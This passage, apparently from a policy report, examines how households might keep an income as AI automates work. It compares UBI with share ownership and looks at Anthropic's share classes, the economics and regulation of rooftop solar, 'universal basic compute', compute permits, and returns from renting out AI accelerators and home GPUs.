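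Drago and Laine base their argument on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil revenue can neglect its people without losing much income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

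Some governments with large resource incomes still look after their people, as Oman's did. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had slightly over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to what rulers think they must do to stay in power. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil.

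A government that doesn't depend on its people's work may still look after them, especially if its institutions were good to begin with. Drago and Laine expect AI to be a harder test of this than oil, because oil states still need some people to run the industry, the army and the bureaucracy. Oil also eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

Trammell and Ho think the argument may be too fatalistic. Essentially every developed country makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people, even though employers place little value on their labour. A wealthy taxpayer who cheats also faces a legal system funded by all the others, so the wealthy in effect enforce the payments on one another.

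These examples are encouraging but not conclusive. Most workers expect to grow old, and many would have to support their parents if the state didn't, so they have reasons to pay for pensions. Robot owners wouldn't have those reasons to pay for a UBI. But in a fully automated economy, people without wages would be a large majority of voters, unlike pensioners today. Much depends on whether elections still decide policy when a government no longer needs its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers.

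If a government could stop paying a universal basic income (UBI), it isn't obvious that shares would be any safer. A share is an entry in a register, and its owner relies on courts and police to enforce it. The same government could tax dividends at 100% or cancel the shares, and governments have taken over funds and retirement accounts before. However, shares can give households powerful allies. If ordinary households hold the same shares as the wealthy, a law that weakens shareholders' rights hurts both groups, whereas a cut to a UBI may save the wealthy money. This protection is weaker if the households' shares are in a special class or a single state fund, because the government can then target them separately.

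Timing may matter more than the form of the payment. Huang and Manning favour spreading ownership, but they accept that a UBI could achieve much of the same effect if it arrived early enough for people to invest in skills and technology. *Position* uses the bargaining-power argument to support a tax on AI use, and also calls for passing it before governments lose their motive to do so. Either policy would be harder to win after people had lost their influence.

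### What votes do shares in AI companies carry?

Ownership gives people influence over AI companies only if their shares carry effective votes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, went public in November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), it and existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, so buyers paid about $93.5 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the sale, describes five classes of shares:

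| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
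| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the filing's warning that Class A votes will generally not affect shareholder decisions or who sits on the board. Issuing more shares doesn't change this. If a government bought every Class A share and divided them equally among its citizens, the citizens would together have 49.9% of the votes on most matters and no say over the trust's directors.

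If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote, their share of the vote follows the split among Class A votes. That share disappears if fewer than three co-founders remain in their company for 90 days, but the trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders can't do so on their own.

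Anthropic says the trust is meant to help balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A household could benefit as part of the public, but it has no vote on how the trustees interpret that purpose.

Anthropic's structure is unusual, but founders keep control of many companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Across all industries, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

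Weak voting rights haven't meant poor returns. In Ritter's data, technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Weak votes may not be the cause, since founders of promising companies may be better able to insist on control. Still, a household that only wants its investment to grow has little reason to avoid such shares. A household that needs a regular income faces more risk, because it can't outvote founders who prefer to reinvest the profits and may have to sell shares to pay its bills.

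## How far can rooftop solar protect a household?

A household that owns solar panels produces electricity it would otherwise have to buy. About 9% of American homes have them, according to SEIA, the US solar industry's trade association. The return comes as a lower electricity bill rather than a dividend, and in most places the utility also credits the household for power it sends to the grid.

### How a system earns money

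Panels produce most of their power around midday, when many people are out. Any solar power the household uses as it is produced replaces power it would have bought, so each kilowatt-hour (kWh, enough to run a 1,000-watt heater for an hour) saves the retail price. The surplus flows to the grid. The household is credited for it at the full retail price under net metering, or at a separate and usually much lower export price under net billing.

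The annual value of a system, V, is:

V = E × [h × p + (1 − h) × x] − M

E is the annual output in kWh, h is the fraction that the household uses itself, p is the retail price, x is the export price and M is the yearly cost of maintenance. Under net metering x equals p, so it makes no difference when the household uses its power. The payback period is the upfront cost, C, divided by V. The lifetime cost per kWh is:

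(C × k + M) / E, where k = r / [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

The factor k spreads the upfront cost over the system's life of n years at an interest rate of r.

Suppose a household installs 7 kW of solar panels, close to the 2024 median of 7.2 kW in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage 2025 Data Update* (2025). At $3 a watt, the system costs $21,000. That price is at the top of the usual range of $2.40 to $3.00 in *How Much Do Solar Panels Cost in 2026?*, a guide by the installer NRG Clean Power. In a fairly sunny place, the system generates about 9,100 kWh a year. The US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts an average US residential electricity price of 18.2 cents per kWh for 2026.

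Ignoring maintenance, the system saves $1,656 a year under net metering and pays for itself in about 13 years. Under net billing, if the household exports half the power at 5 cents per kWh, it saves $1,056 a year and payback takes 20 years. Over 25 years, with interest at 4% after inflation, the power costs about 15 cents per kWh. That is less than the retail price but three times the export price, so a household under net billing loses money on the power it sells and would do better with a smaller system.

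The system returns about 6% a year after inflation under net metering and just under 2% under net billing, compared with the 4% assumed for shares in the earlier examples. The solar figures assume that electricity prices keep pace with inflation and that the panels are worthless after 25 years. Households also pay no tax on the money they save by buying less power. Actual returns are somewhat lower, since panels lose about half a percent of their output each year and the inverter, which converts their output to household current, often needs replacing once.

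Payback time varies widely by location. In August 2026, the average electricity price across all customer types was 29 cents per kilowatt-hour in California and 9 cents in North Dakota, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). At 29 cents, the example system would pay for itself in 8 years under net metering and 14 under net billing. At 9 cents, it would take about 26 years even under net metering, which is longer than many systems last.

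### Batteries, loans and the lost tax credit

A battery lets a household use its midday solar power in the evening instead of exporting it. The battery loses roughly a tenth of what goes in, so each kWh stored saves about 0.9p − x, where p is the retail price per kWh and x is the export payment. Under net metering with a flat price, the battery saves nothing, because each kWh exported at midday already offsets the price of one bought in the evening.

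A typical home battery holds 13.5 kWh and costs about $14,500, based on average quotes of $1,074 per kWh of capacity in late 2025 (Electrek, 2026). If the household in the example shifts 10 kWh a day, it saves another $415 a year. At that rate the battery takes 35 years to pay back, while most warranties last about ten. At Californian prices the payback is still 19 years. Batteries pay back faster where evening power costs much more than midday power, and some buyers want them mainly for blackouts. In California, the share of new home solar systems with a battery rose from 14% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory links to the state's switch away from net metering.

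Borrowing can turn the saving into a loss. The median solar loan had a 7.5% interest rate in the first half of 2025, according to Solar Builder's *EnergySage report*. Over 20 years, a $21,000 loan at that rate costs about $2,060 a year, which is $400 more than the system saves under net metering and $1,000 more than it saves under net billing. If electricity prices rise by 3.5% a year, the saving under net metering matches the loan payment after six or seven years. Borrowers also tend to pay more for the system itself, partly because lenders' fees go into the price. In 2024 the median price was $4.70 a watt with a loan and $3.50 in cash.

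A household that buys solar panels with a loan still owes fixed payments if it loses its wages. Paying cash avoids the debt but uses $21,000 of savings that would then be unavailable for food in an emergency.

Until the end of 2025, American homeowners could claim 30% of the cost as a federal tax credit (IRS, 2025), worth $6,300 in the example. The installer had to finish the job by then, as the Congressional Research Service's *Expiration and Carryforward Rules for the Residential Clean Energy Credit* explains. EnergySage's *Marketplace Report*, based on quotes from its comparison site, shows the average payback rising from 7.4 to 10.4 years as the credit ended. These paybacks are shorter than those in the example mainly because EnergySage's customers received quotes of about $2.49 a watt and probably live where electricity is expensive.

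The credit was flawed as protection against job loss because it only reduced income tax. Someone who owed little tax had to carry the unused part forward to later years.

### Why Australians pay so much less

Australian households typically pay around A$1 (roughly 70 US cents) a watt after an upfront subsidy. At that price, the example system would cost $4,900 and pay for itself in about five years, even if the household sold half its output to the grid at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour.

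| 7 kW system, US electricity prices | Upfront cost | Annual saving | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net metering | $21,000 | $1,656 | 13 years |
| Net metering with the former 30% credit | $14,700 | $1,656 | 9 years |
| Half exported at 5 cents | $21,000 | $1,056 | 20 years |
| Half exported at 5 cents, plus a battery | $35,500 | $1,471 | 24 years |
| Half exported at 5 cents, Australian cost | $4,900 | $1,056 | 5 years |

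The subsidy explains only part of the gap. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that panels and inverters make up about a fifth of what Americans pay. The rest goes to finding customers, permits, labour, wiring, financing fees and profit. Australian installers get permits faster and spend less on sales, partly because so many people already have panels. Halving the American price to $1.50 a watt would help a buyer more than bringing back the tax credit. However, NRG Clean Power expects new US tariffs that took effect on 4 December 2026 to add 3% to 5% to the cost of a system.

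Australians are now buying batteries as well. The Clean Energy Council (2026), an industry body, counted more than 183,245 sales in the second half of 2025, four times as many as a year earlier. A federal battery subsidy began that July, so the increase doesn't prove that batteries pay for themselves without the subsidy.

### One bill, not a wage

Rooftop solar can't save a household much more than the household spends on electricity. A typical American home uses about 10,500 kWh a year, which costs around $1,900 at current prices. Bills peak in summer, and the average reached $217 in July 2026, according to Heatmap's *Electricity Bills Were Higher Than Ever in July* (2026). Eliminating the whole bill would replace only about 3% of a $60,000 wage, and the limit is lower still because panels don't reduce fixed monthly charges. The example system replaces 2.8% of that wage under net metering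 and 1.8% under net billing.

Research on actual homes has similar results. PV Tech's *LBNL* describes a Berkeley study in which the median solar household saved $1,987 a year, or 1.7% of its income, which implies an income of about $117,000. For a household earning $40,000, the same saving would be 5% of income.

Panels are good value, at least under net metering. A household would need about $41,000 in shares to get the same $1,656 a year at a 4% payout rate, roughly twice what the panels cost. But a second identical system would export nearly everything it produced, so at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour it would earn $455 a year and take 46 years to pay back. Replacing a $60,000 wage by selling power at that price would take about 130 such systems.

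A household can raise the ceiling by moving other energy costs onto its electricity bill. An electric car driven 12,000 miles a year needs about 3,500 kWh. If the owner charges it with surplus solar power, that power costs only the $175 in export credits that the owner gives up, far less than petrol. The household has to buy the car first, and it has to be at home around midday. (Someone who has lost a job may at least find the second part easier.)

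Solar savings also don't depend on the stock market or on whether any particular AI company makes money. In the downturn described earlier, where share prices fall and employers cut jobs in the same month, the panels would still save the household the same amount.

### Are data centres raising household bills?

If AI raises the price of electricity, solar panels become more valuable at a time when households may need the help. The average US residential price rose from 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 to 18.2 cents in 2026, and EIA forecasts 18.7 cents for 2027. EUCI, an energy training company, reports that demand grew by 0.2% a year in the 2010s but by 2.1% between 2024 and 2025. It lists data centres, manufacturing and electrification among the causes of the faster growth. EnergyNow (2026) reports an official forecast that businesses, including data centres, would use more electricity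 than homes in 2026 for the first time on record, though homes were still slightly ahead through August.

The clearest evidence that data centres raise household bills comes from PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and for Washington, DC. Through its "capacity" auctions, power plants receive payments for promising to be available at peak times. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction, or 63%, to data centres, including some not yet built. Electricity suppliers pass this cost on to households. In northern Illinois, customers of the utility ComEd pay 10.1 cents per kWh for supply, about 53% more than two years earlier (Chilsen, 2026, *CUB alerts ComEd customers of new power price*). Chilsen's consumer group blames both data centres and PJM's slowness in connecting new wind and solar farms.

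Electricity prices across the states fit this explanation only loosely. In November 2025 the largest increases were in Washington DC, Pennsylvania and Ohio, all in the PJM grid region, at 19% to 26% over the year (Utility Dive). In August 2026 the largest were in Hawaii and Georgia, which are outside PJM. Hawaii has few data centres and burns a lot of oil for power.

Much of the national increase in bills has causes other than data centres. ConsumerAffairs' *Your electric bill will probably go up in 2026* identifies spending on the grid, including transmission lines and protection against storms and wildfires, as the biggest pressure on bills. Martucci (2026), in *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher*, cites a Berkeley study which found that regulators approved 64% of the money utilities requested in rate increases over the past five years. New demand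 can lower prices if the grid has spare capacity, because it spreads the fixed cost of the wires over more sales. Another Berkeley study found this pattern across states between 2019 and 2024. So data centres have very probably raised bills in PJM, where supply is short, but their effect on the national average is uncertain.

Each extra cent per kWh on the retail price increases the example system's annual saving by $91 under net metering, or by about $46 under net billing if the household exports half its output. If the retail price doubled, a typical household's bill would rise by about $1,900. The panels would offset about $1,650 of that under net metering, or $830 under net billing if the export price didn't change. That is decent insurance against one consequence of AI, provided the increase comes through the price per kWh. A higher fixed charge would cost solar households as much as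 everyone else.

Politicians may also remove the need for this insurance. California's legislature passed a bill on data centre electricity rates in 2026 (DiGangi 2026, *Wildfire costs loom over California legislative session*). In Illinois, a proposed law would require data centres that want a guaranteed supply to bring their own new clean power. If such laws work, solar owners will save less, but every household will have a lower bill, including those that can't install panels.

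### Who has panels, and who can't

Solar households have above-average incomes. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's data, households that installed panels in 2024 had a median income of $122,000, 39% above the median for their county. The gap is narrowing slowly. The median for households that installed in 2010 is $145,000.

Much of the income gap between solar households and households overall comes from home ownership. *Residential Solar-Adopter Income and Demographic Trends* (2023) gives a median income of $117,000 for households that installed solar in 2022, compared with $86,000 for all homeowners and $69,000 for all households. The gap essentially vanishes when solar households are compared only with homeowners in the same neighbourhood. In 2024, 92% of home solar systems went on detached single-family houses. Renters don't own a roof to put panels on, and landlords have little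 reason to pay for panels that lower their tenants' bills.

Leasing removes the upfront cost, because a company owns the panels and the household pays rent or buys the power at an agreed price. Such third-party ownership grew from 26% of new home systems in 2023 to 43% in 2024, and lower-income households use it more. It has also had a tax advantage since 2025, because leasing companies can claim a commercial credit for longer than homeowners could claim theirs.

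But a household that leases doesn't own productive capital, and most of the return goes to the company. Suppose the company charges 15 cents per kWh for everything the example system produces, or $1,365 a year. Under net metering, the household gains $291 a year. Under net billing, the power is worth $1,056, so the household loses $309. The contracts often last 20 years or more, and many include annual price increases. The company may also go out of business before the contract ends. SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the second-largest national installer went bankrupt and forecasts that the home solar market will shrink significantly in 2026.

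Renters can use community solar, in which a household subscribes to part of a solar farm elsewhere and gets credits on its own electricity bill. Subscribers usually pay slightly less for the credits than they are worth. At a 10% discount, credits of $1,500 a year save a household $150. Subscribers generally own no part of the farm, so the subscription is closer to a discount than to capital. Developers installed 231 megawatts of community solar in the second quarter of 2026, 14% less than a year earlier, according to SEIA. California settled the details of its scheme in June, and the campaign group CLASS called it "unworkable" (Casey (2026), in *CPUC finalises community solar scheme*).

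Plug-in panels are the only option that a renter can really own. They hang from a balcony or stand in a yard and supply power through an ordinary socket, and tenants can take them when they move. Germans have registered more than a million. California's governor signed a law allowing them in October 2026 (Lewis, 2026, *California gives the green light to balcony solar*).

A 1,200-watt balcony solar kit might produce 1,200 kWh a year. If a tenant uses three-quarters of that and gets nothing for the rest, the kit saves about $164 a year at the average US price and $261 at Californian prices. At $2 a watt, it would pay for itself in about 15 years at the average US price and 9 years at Californian prices. Either saving is less than half a percent of a $60,000 wage.

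### Do solar owners shift costs to their neighbours?

Utilities recover most of the cost of the grid through the price per kWh. Suppose 100 homes each use 10,000 kWh a year and pay 20 cents per kWh towards wires and other fixed costs, which come to $200,000. Ten of them install enough net-metered panels to bring their net use to zero. They still draw power from the grid every night, but no longer pay towards its fixed costs. If those costs stay the same, the utility has to raise the charge to 22.2 cents, and each of the other 90 homes pays $222 more a year.

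In 2022, California's Public Utilities Commission found that net metering credited rooftop solar customers with 3.8 to 5.4 times what their exports were worth to the system, raised rates for everyone else, and harmed low-income customers most. The California Court of Appeal summarises these findings in *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2026). The commission named the costs shifted to other customers as one of three main causes of the state's high electricity rates, alongside the wires and wildfire prevention. In 2013, legislative staff had estimated those shifted costs at about $60 million. The state's Public Advocates Office, which represents ratepayers, put them at $8.5 billion for 2024.

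Solar advocates dispute that the grid costs the same whether or not households install panels. They argue that rooftop solar reduces the need for new power lines, which are expensive and earn profits for the utilities. They also object to counting power that a household makes and uses itself as part of a cost shift, because buying an efficient fridge also reduces what a household pays towards the grid and isn't called a cost shift. The economist Richard McCann, working for California's solar trade association, adjusted the $8.5 billion estimate on these and other points and calculated a net benefit to other customers of about $1.5 billion. The Environmental Working Group, which sued over the new rules, says that utilities see rooftop solar as their main competition (PV Tech's *Advocacy groups petition California Supreme Court over NEM 3*).

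Both estimates come from organisations with a side to defend. The fridge comparison is fair for power used at home, but it doesn't justify paying 30 cents per kWh for exports that the utility could replace for 6 or 8. California probably does have a cost shift, because its retail price is far above the value of the power. Still, $8.5 billion looks like the high end. The effect is tiny in states with few panels. A 2017 analysis by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put the national effect at no more than 0.03 cents per kWh.

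Moving grid costs into a fixed monthly charge would stop the shift. California has introduced a charge of about $24, and poorer households pay less. But fixed charges make panels less worthwhile and raise bills for people who use little power.

A government can't protect every household with full retail credit, because the credit depends on other households paying for the grid. If all 100 homes in the example brought their net use to zero, nobody would pay the $200,000.

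### When regulators change the terms

A regulator can make rooftop panels lose their value without confiscating them, by lowering the price paid for exported electricity or adding a charge. Households that have already paid for a system can't easily move their money elsewhere.

Nevada tried this in December 2015, when its utilities commission approved new rates for solar customers. In the south of the state, the rates would have raised the monthly fixed charge from about $13 to about $39 and lowered the export credit in steps from about 11 cents to under 3. They also applied to some 17,000 households that already had panels. For a system like the one in the example, the annual saving would eventually have fallen from about $1,000 to about $310. Large installers stopped selling in the state, and homeowners protested and sued. In September 2016 the commission restored the old terms for 20 years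 for existing customers and those who had already applied. A 2017 law restored credits for new customers, starting at 95% of the retail price and falling to 75% as more people installed panels.

Spain went further with a 2015 decree that charged people for using their own solar power, on the grounds that they still relied on the grid as a backup. Opponents called it the "sun tax". Most homes were exempt from the main charge because their connections were 10 kW or less, but small producers were paid nothing for the power they exported, and the rules put off many buyers. Spain repealed the charge in October 2018, after a change of government, and from 2019 it credited exports on household bills.

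Both reversals took less than four years, and solar companies and owners campaigned for each. Even so, the episodes show that savings from using one's own solar power are safer than income from exporting it. In the example, half of the $1,656 comes from exports, and a regulator can cut that half by changing a single price. To cut the other half, it has to raise fixed charges or, as Spain did, charge people for power that never leaves their home. A household that uses a larger share of its own power is therefore less exposed to politics. This favors a smaller system and makes the case for a battery stronger than the 35-year payback suggests.

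California changed the terms mainly for new solar customers. It had credited exported solar power at the full retail rate since the 1990s. The legislature ordered a replacement in 2013, and the commission adopted net billing in December 2022. Customers who applied before April 2023 kept their old terms for 20 years. For new customers, the commission aimed for a nine-year payback on panels without a battery, at a time when buyers could still claim the 30% federal credit. NRG Clean Power now estimates a payback of 7 to 16 years, depending on the utility. The commission also offered new customers a temporary bonus on exports, which was larger for poorer households. Sign-ups fell significantly after the change, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Solar panel reimbursements to remain low under California appeals court ruling*.

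Three environmental groups sued, arguing that the commission had ignored some benefits of rooftop solar and done too little for disadvantaged communities. The Court of Appeal upheld net billing in 2023. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the lower court had deferred too much to the commission, and sent the case back without deciding whether the policy was lawful. The Court of Appeal applied the stricter standard and upheld net billing again in March 2026. In April the groups asked the Supreme Court to intervene again, and a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity accused the appeals court of having "rubberstamp[ed]" the commission's decision.

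Solar owners have done better in Arizona. In October 2026 the state's Court of Appeals refused to reconsider a ruling against the Grid Access Charge, an extra fee that the utility Arizona Public Service charges its solar customers. The court objected to violations of due process, according to *Arizona Court of Appeals Decision Once Again Rejects Unfair “Solar Tax”* (Lozano, 2026), written for the advocacy group Vote Solar. That objection is to how regulators approved the fee, so they could presumably approve a similar one after a proper hearing.

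## Can households own the computing power that AI runs on?

A household can buy computing hardware and rent it out, much as it can buy solar panels and sell the power. Compute is an attractive thing to own because it may become the scarce input that earns most of the income once AI can do the work. But people use "owning compute" for four different arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the household has | What it gets |
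|---|---|---|
| Hardware at home | A machine it can use, rent out or sell | Rent, or lower spending on AI services |
| A share in a data centre | Part of a company, cooperative or fund that owns machines | Part of the profit |
| A tradable right to processing time | A claim on time on someone else's machines | AI use, or cash if it sells the right |
| Free AI credits | Permission to use an AI service up to a limit | AI use only |

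Only hardware and shares in data centres are productive capital. Processing rights and credits are closer to vouchers, because someone else owns the machines, keeps the profit and decides what to build next. A right that the household can sell is worth its market price, but credits that it can't sell are often worth less than their face value. For example, a household that receives $500 of credits but would have spent only $100 on AI saves $100 and gets extra use that it values at less than the remaining $400.

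### Universal basic compute

The best-known proposal comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In March 2024 he predicted that compute would be "the currency of the future", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Two months later he suggested "universal basic compute" as an alternative to UBI. Everyone would get a slice of the compute behind GPT-7, a future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* transcribes the remark, in which he described the slice as owning part of the productivity. By the definitions above, the slice is a tradable right.

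Altman was more tentative in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He listed a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth among the "strange-sounding ideas" OpenAI was open to, but added that simply making AI as cheap as possible might achieve the same thing.

Later that year, Altman gave figures for the idea in a conversation with the comedian Theo Von. In his example, AI produces 20 quintillion tokens a year. Companies would sell 12 quintillion as they do now, and the world's 8 billion people would share the other 8 quintillion equally. Altman said each person would get a trillion tokens, but Moneywise's *Sam Altman wants ‘universal extreme wealth’ for all Americans* points out that the correct figure is a billion.

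A billion tokens would be worth about $500 at 50 cents per million, the average price in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. At that price, all 20 quintillion tokens would cost $10 trillion. AI compute outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $100 billion a year, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. So either demand would have to grow roughly a hundredfold or the price would have to collapse. Dividing 40% of $100 billion among 8 billion people gives each person $5 a year.

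It also matters whether people receive a fixed number of tokens or a fixed percentage of the total. *Three Observations* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, which would turn a $500 grant into $50 after one year. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives a more recent example. In a single month, the average price of a token fell by 39%, but customers used so many more tokens that total spending rose by 8%. Someone with a fixed number of tokens would have lost 39% of their value, while someone with a fixed percentage would have gained 8%. (Part of the fall in the average may come from customers switching to cheaper models.)

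By April 2026 Altman was describing "universal basic compute" as one of several ideas with "nice branding", though he still preferred giving people access to compute over a monthly stipend. In OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), he argued that if compute stays scarce, the richest people and companies will bid up its price, and that the best long-term remedy is to build far more of it. He also expected people to eventually need new ways to own part of the gains. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published the same day, proposes separate policies for access and ownership. A "Right to AI" would provide affordable access, and a public wealth fund would give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth.

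Soon afterwards Altman said he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once had, and called for collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". Weeks, who quotes him in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, objects that nobody can pay rent with compute, and that an allowance from an AI company treats people as customers, whereas a government payment would treat them as citizens. Households could resell their compute to pay rent, but only at whatever price the market offered.

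A compute allowance protects people against expensive AI more than against lost wages. If compute is scarce, the allowance guarantees access and sells for a good price. But it sells for little when compute is plentiful, which is probably also when replacing workers with AI is cheapest.

### Permits for compute and robots

The state-issued scheme that Growiec and colleagues survey comes from *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen and co-authors, 2026). Countries would agree to cap their production of compute and robots, and to confine AI-run industry to special economic zones. Companies would bid for tradable permits to build within the cap. The state would pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend", so households would receive money but no compute.

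In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, this is equivalent to a tax on capital that funds a UBI linked to capital income, so ownership stays as concentrated as before. Companies have to pay before they build, which makes evasion harder than under an ordinary capital tax, especially if inspectors monitor the zones closely. The researchers are less hopeful about a tax on tokens because they expect software's share of income to shrink.

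The dividend would depend on how tight the cap is. Suppose a machine costs $35,000 to build and will earn $50,000 over its life after running costs. Ignoring interest, a company would pay up to $15,000 for the permit. If the cap is so loose that competition drives those earnings down to $35,000, the permit is worth nothing. A government that wants a bigger dividend can sell more permits, but each extra one lowers the price of the rest. Selling more would also weaken the cap, which other countries agreed to for reasons that may be unrelated to household income.

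### What can one accelerator earn?

An accelerator is a chip for the calculations that AI needs. One of the most widely rented is Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. An owner's total gain, G, from renting one out for n years and then selling it is:

G = Σ [8,760 × u × R × (1 − d)^(t−1) − M] + C × (1 − d)^n − C

The sum runs from year t = 1 to n, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. R is the hourly rent in the first year, u is the fraction of hours with a paying customer, M is the yearly running cost and C is the purchase price. The most important term is d, the yearly fall in rents. For simplicity, the formula uses the same rate for the fall in resale value.

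In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, according to an index of transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, but an owner can't count on getting that much.

Suppose the accelerator costs $35,000, including its share of a server and network equipment, and $4,000 a year to run. About $840 of the running cost is electricity, assuming the machine draws 1.2 kW including cooling and power costs 8 cents per kWh. The rest covers space, repairs and staff. If customers rent the machine 70% of the time, it brings in $16,800 in the first year, or $12,800 after running costs. The table shows the results over four years.

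| Yearly fall in rents and resale value | Total gain at 70% use | Yearly return at 70% use | Total gain at 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $51,200 | 37% | $32,000 |
| 10% | $29,700 | 25% | $13,200 |
| 20% | $12,900 | 13% | −$1,200 |
| 30% | About zero | 0% | −$12,200 |
| 40% | −$9,900 | −15% | −$20,300 |

An owner who finds customers 70% of the time breaks even if rents fall by 30% a year, while one who finds them 50% of the time breaks even if rents fall by about 19% a year. Paying $10,000 less for the machine would improve the result by about $7,600 if rents fall by 30% a year, but that isn't enough to remove the risk.

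The H100's history covers most of the range in the table. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reports that the chip's rental price fell by 70%, from a peak of over $8 an hour to around $2.50. The chip was about three years old, so the price fell by at least a third a year on average. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* shows that the price of a one-year rental contract then rose by almost 40% as demand for AI surged, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

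Resale values have held up much better than the early fall in rents suggested. Blockworks reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value, a loss of only 5% or 6% a year. This is good evidence against the prediction, which Blockworks attributes to the investor Michael Burry, that such chips would be obsolete within two or three years. But the 80% figure reflects prices during a shortage. If enough new data centres open, or if customers need less AI than they expected, rents and resale values could fall together.

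The industry as a whole earned only a modest margin even during the shortage. In early 2026, its quarterly revenue was $25 billion and its depreciation, the accounting charge for machines losing value, was $21 billion. That left $4 billion a quarter for electricity, staff and the owners' return.

A household that lives on rent from accelerators has to set some of it aside to replace them. If the machine in the example loses 20% of its value in the first year, $7,000 of the $12,800 has to go towards the next one, and the household can spend $5,800. Replacing a $60,000 wage would then take about ten accelerators, costing roughly $360,000. That is far less than the $1.5 million needed in shares at a 4% payout rate, but it only works if rents don't fall. If the machine loses 37% of its value, the household has nothing left to spend. A household with ten H100s also has all of this capital in one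 model of chip.

### Why data centres do better than home computers

Data centres can negotiate lower electricity prices than households. At the average US household price of 18.2 cents per kWh, the machine in the example would use about $1,900 of electricity a year instead of $840. Most houses also couldn't run many of these machines. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW, while an ordinary American wall circuit can supply less than 2 kW.

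Large AI models don't fit on a single chip, so they run on many chips that constantly exchange data. The links between H100 chips in the same server carry thousands of times more data per second than home broadband. A network of home computers therefore can't easily compete for the work that pays best, but it can still do jobs that split into independent pieces, such as rendering the frames of a film or running copies of a small model.

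Data centres also keep their machines busier by sharing them among many customers. Suppose 100 people each need an accelerator 30% of the time, at random times. If everyone owns one, each machine is idle 70% of the time. If they share, they need 30 machines on average, and 40 are enough about 99% of the time. Those 40 machines are busy 75% of the time. In practice people tend to need compute during the same hours, but a large provider can partly solve this by serving several time zones.

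Households can rent out graphics cards, the consumer versions of these chips, through online marketplaces. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the RTX 5090, one of Nvidia's most powerful cards for home computers, from 13.8 cents an hour and the older RTX 4090 from 6 cents. Running the 5090 at full power costs about 10.5 cents an hour at the average household electricity price, leaving 3.3 cents. If someone rented it every hour of the year, the owner would make about $290 before the marketplace's fee, on a card that launched at $2,000. The 4090 would lose money at 6 cents an hour, because its electricity costs about 8 cents.

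These seem to be the lowest offers, so they probably understate what a typical owner can charge. The same site lists a version of the H100 from 16 cents an hour, a small fraction of what most customers pay. If the owner of a 5090 could charge 40 cents an hour and find customers half the time, the card would make about $1,300 a year before fees. A household with solar panels that gets only 5 cents per kWh for exported power could run the card on its midday surplus for about 3 cents an hour. Renting it out at the lowest price for five hours a day would bring in roughly $200 a year.

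### Running a model at home

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make home hardware useful even without customers. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. The model has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Compressed to four bits each, they take up 13.5 gigabytes and fit easily in a 5090's memory.

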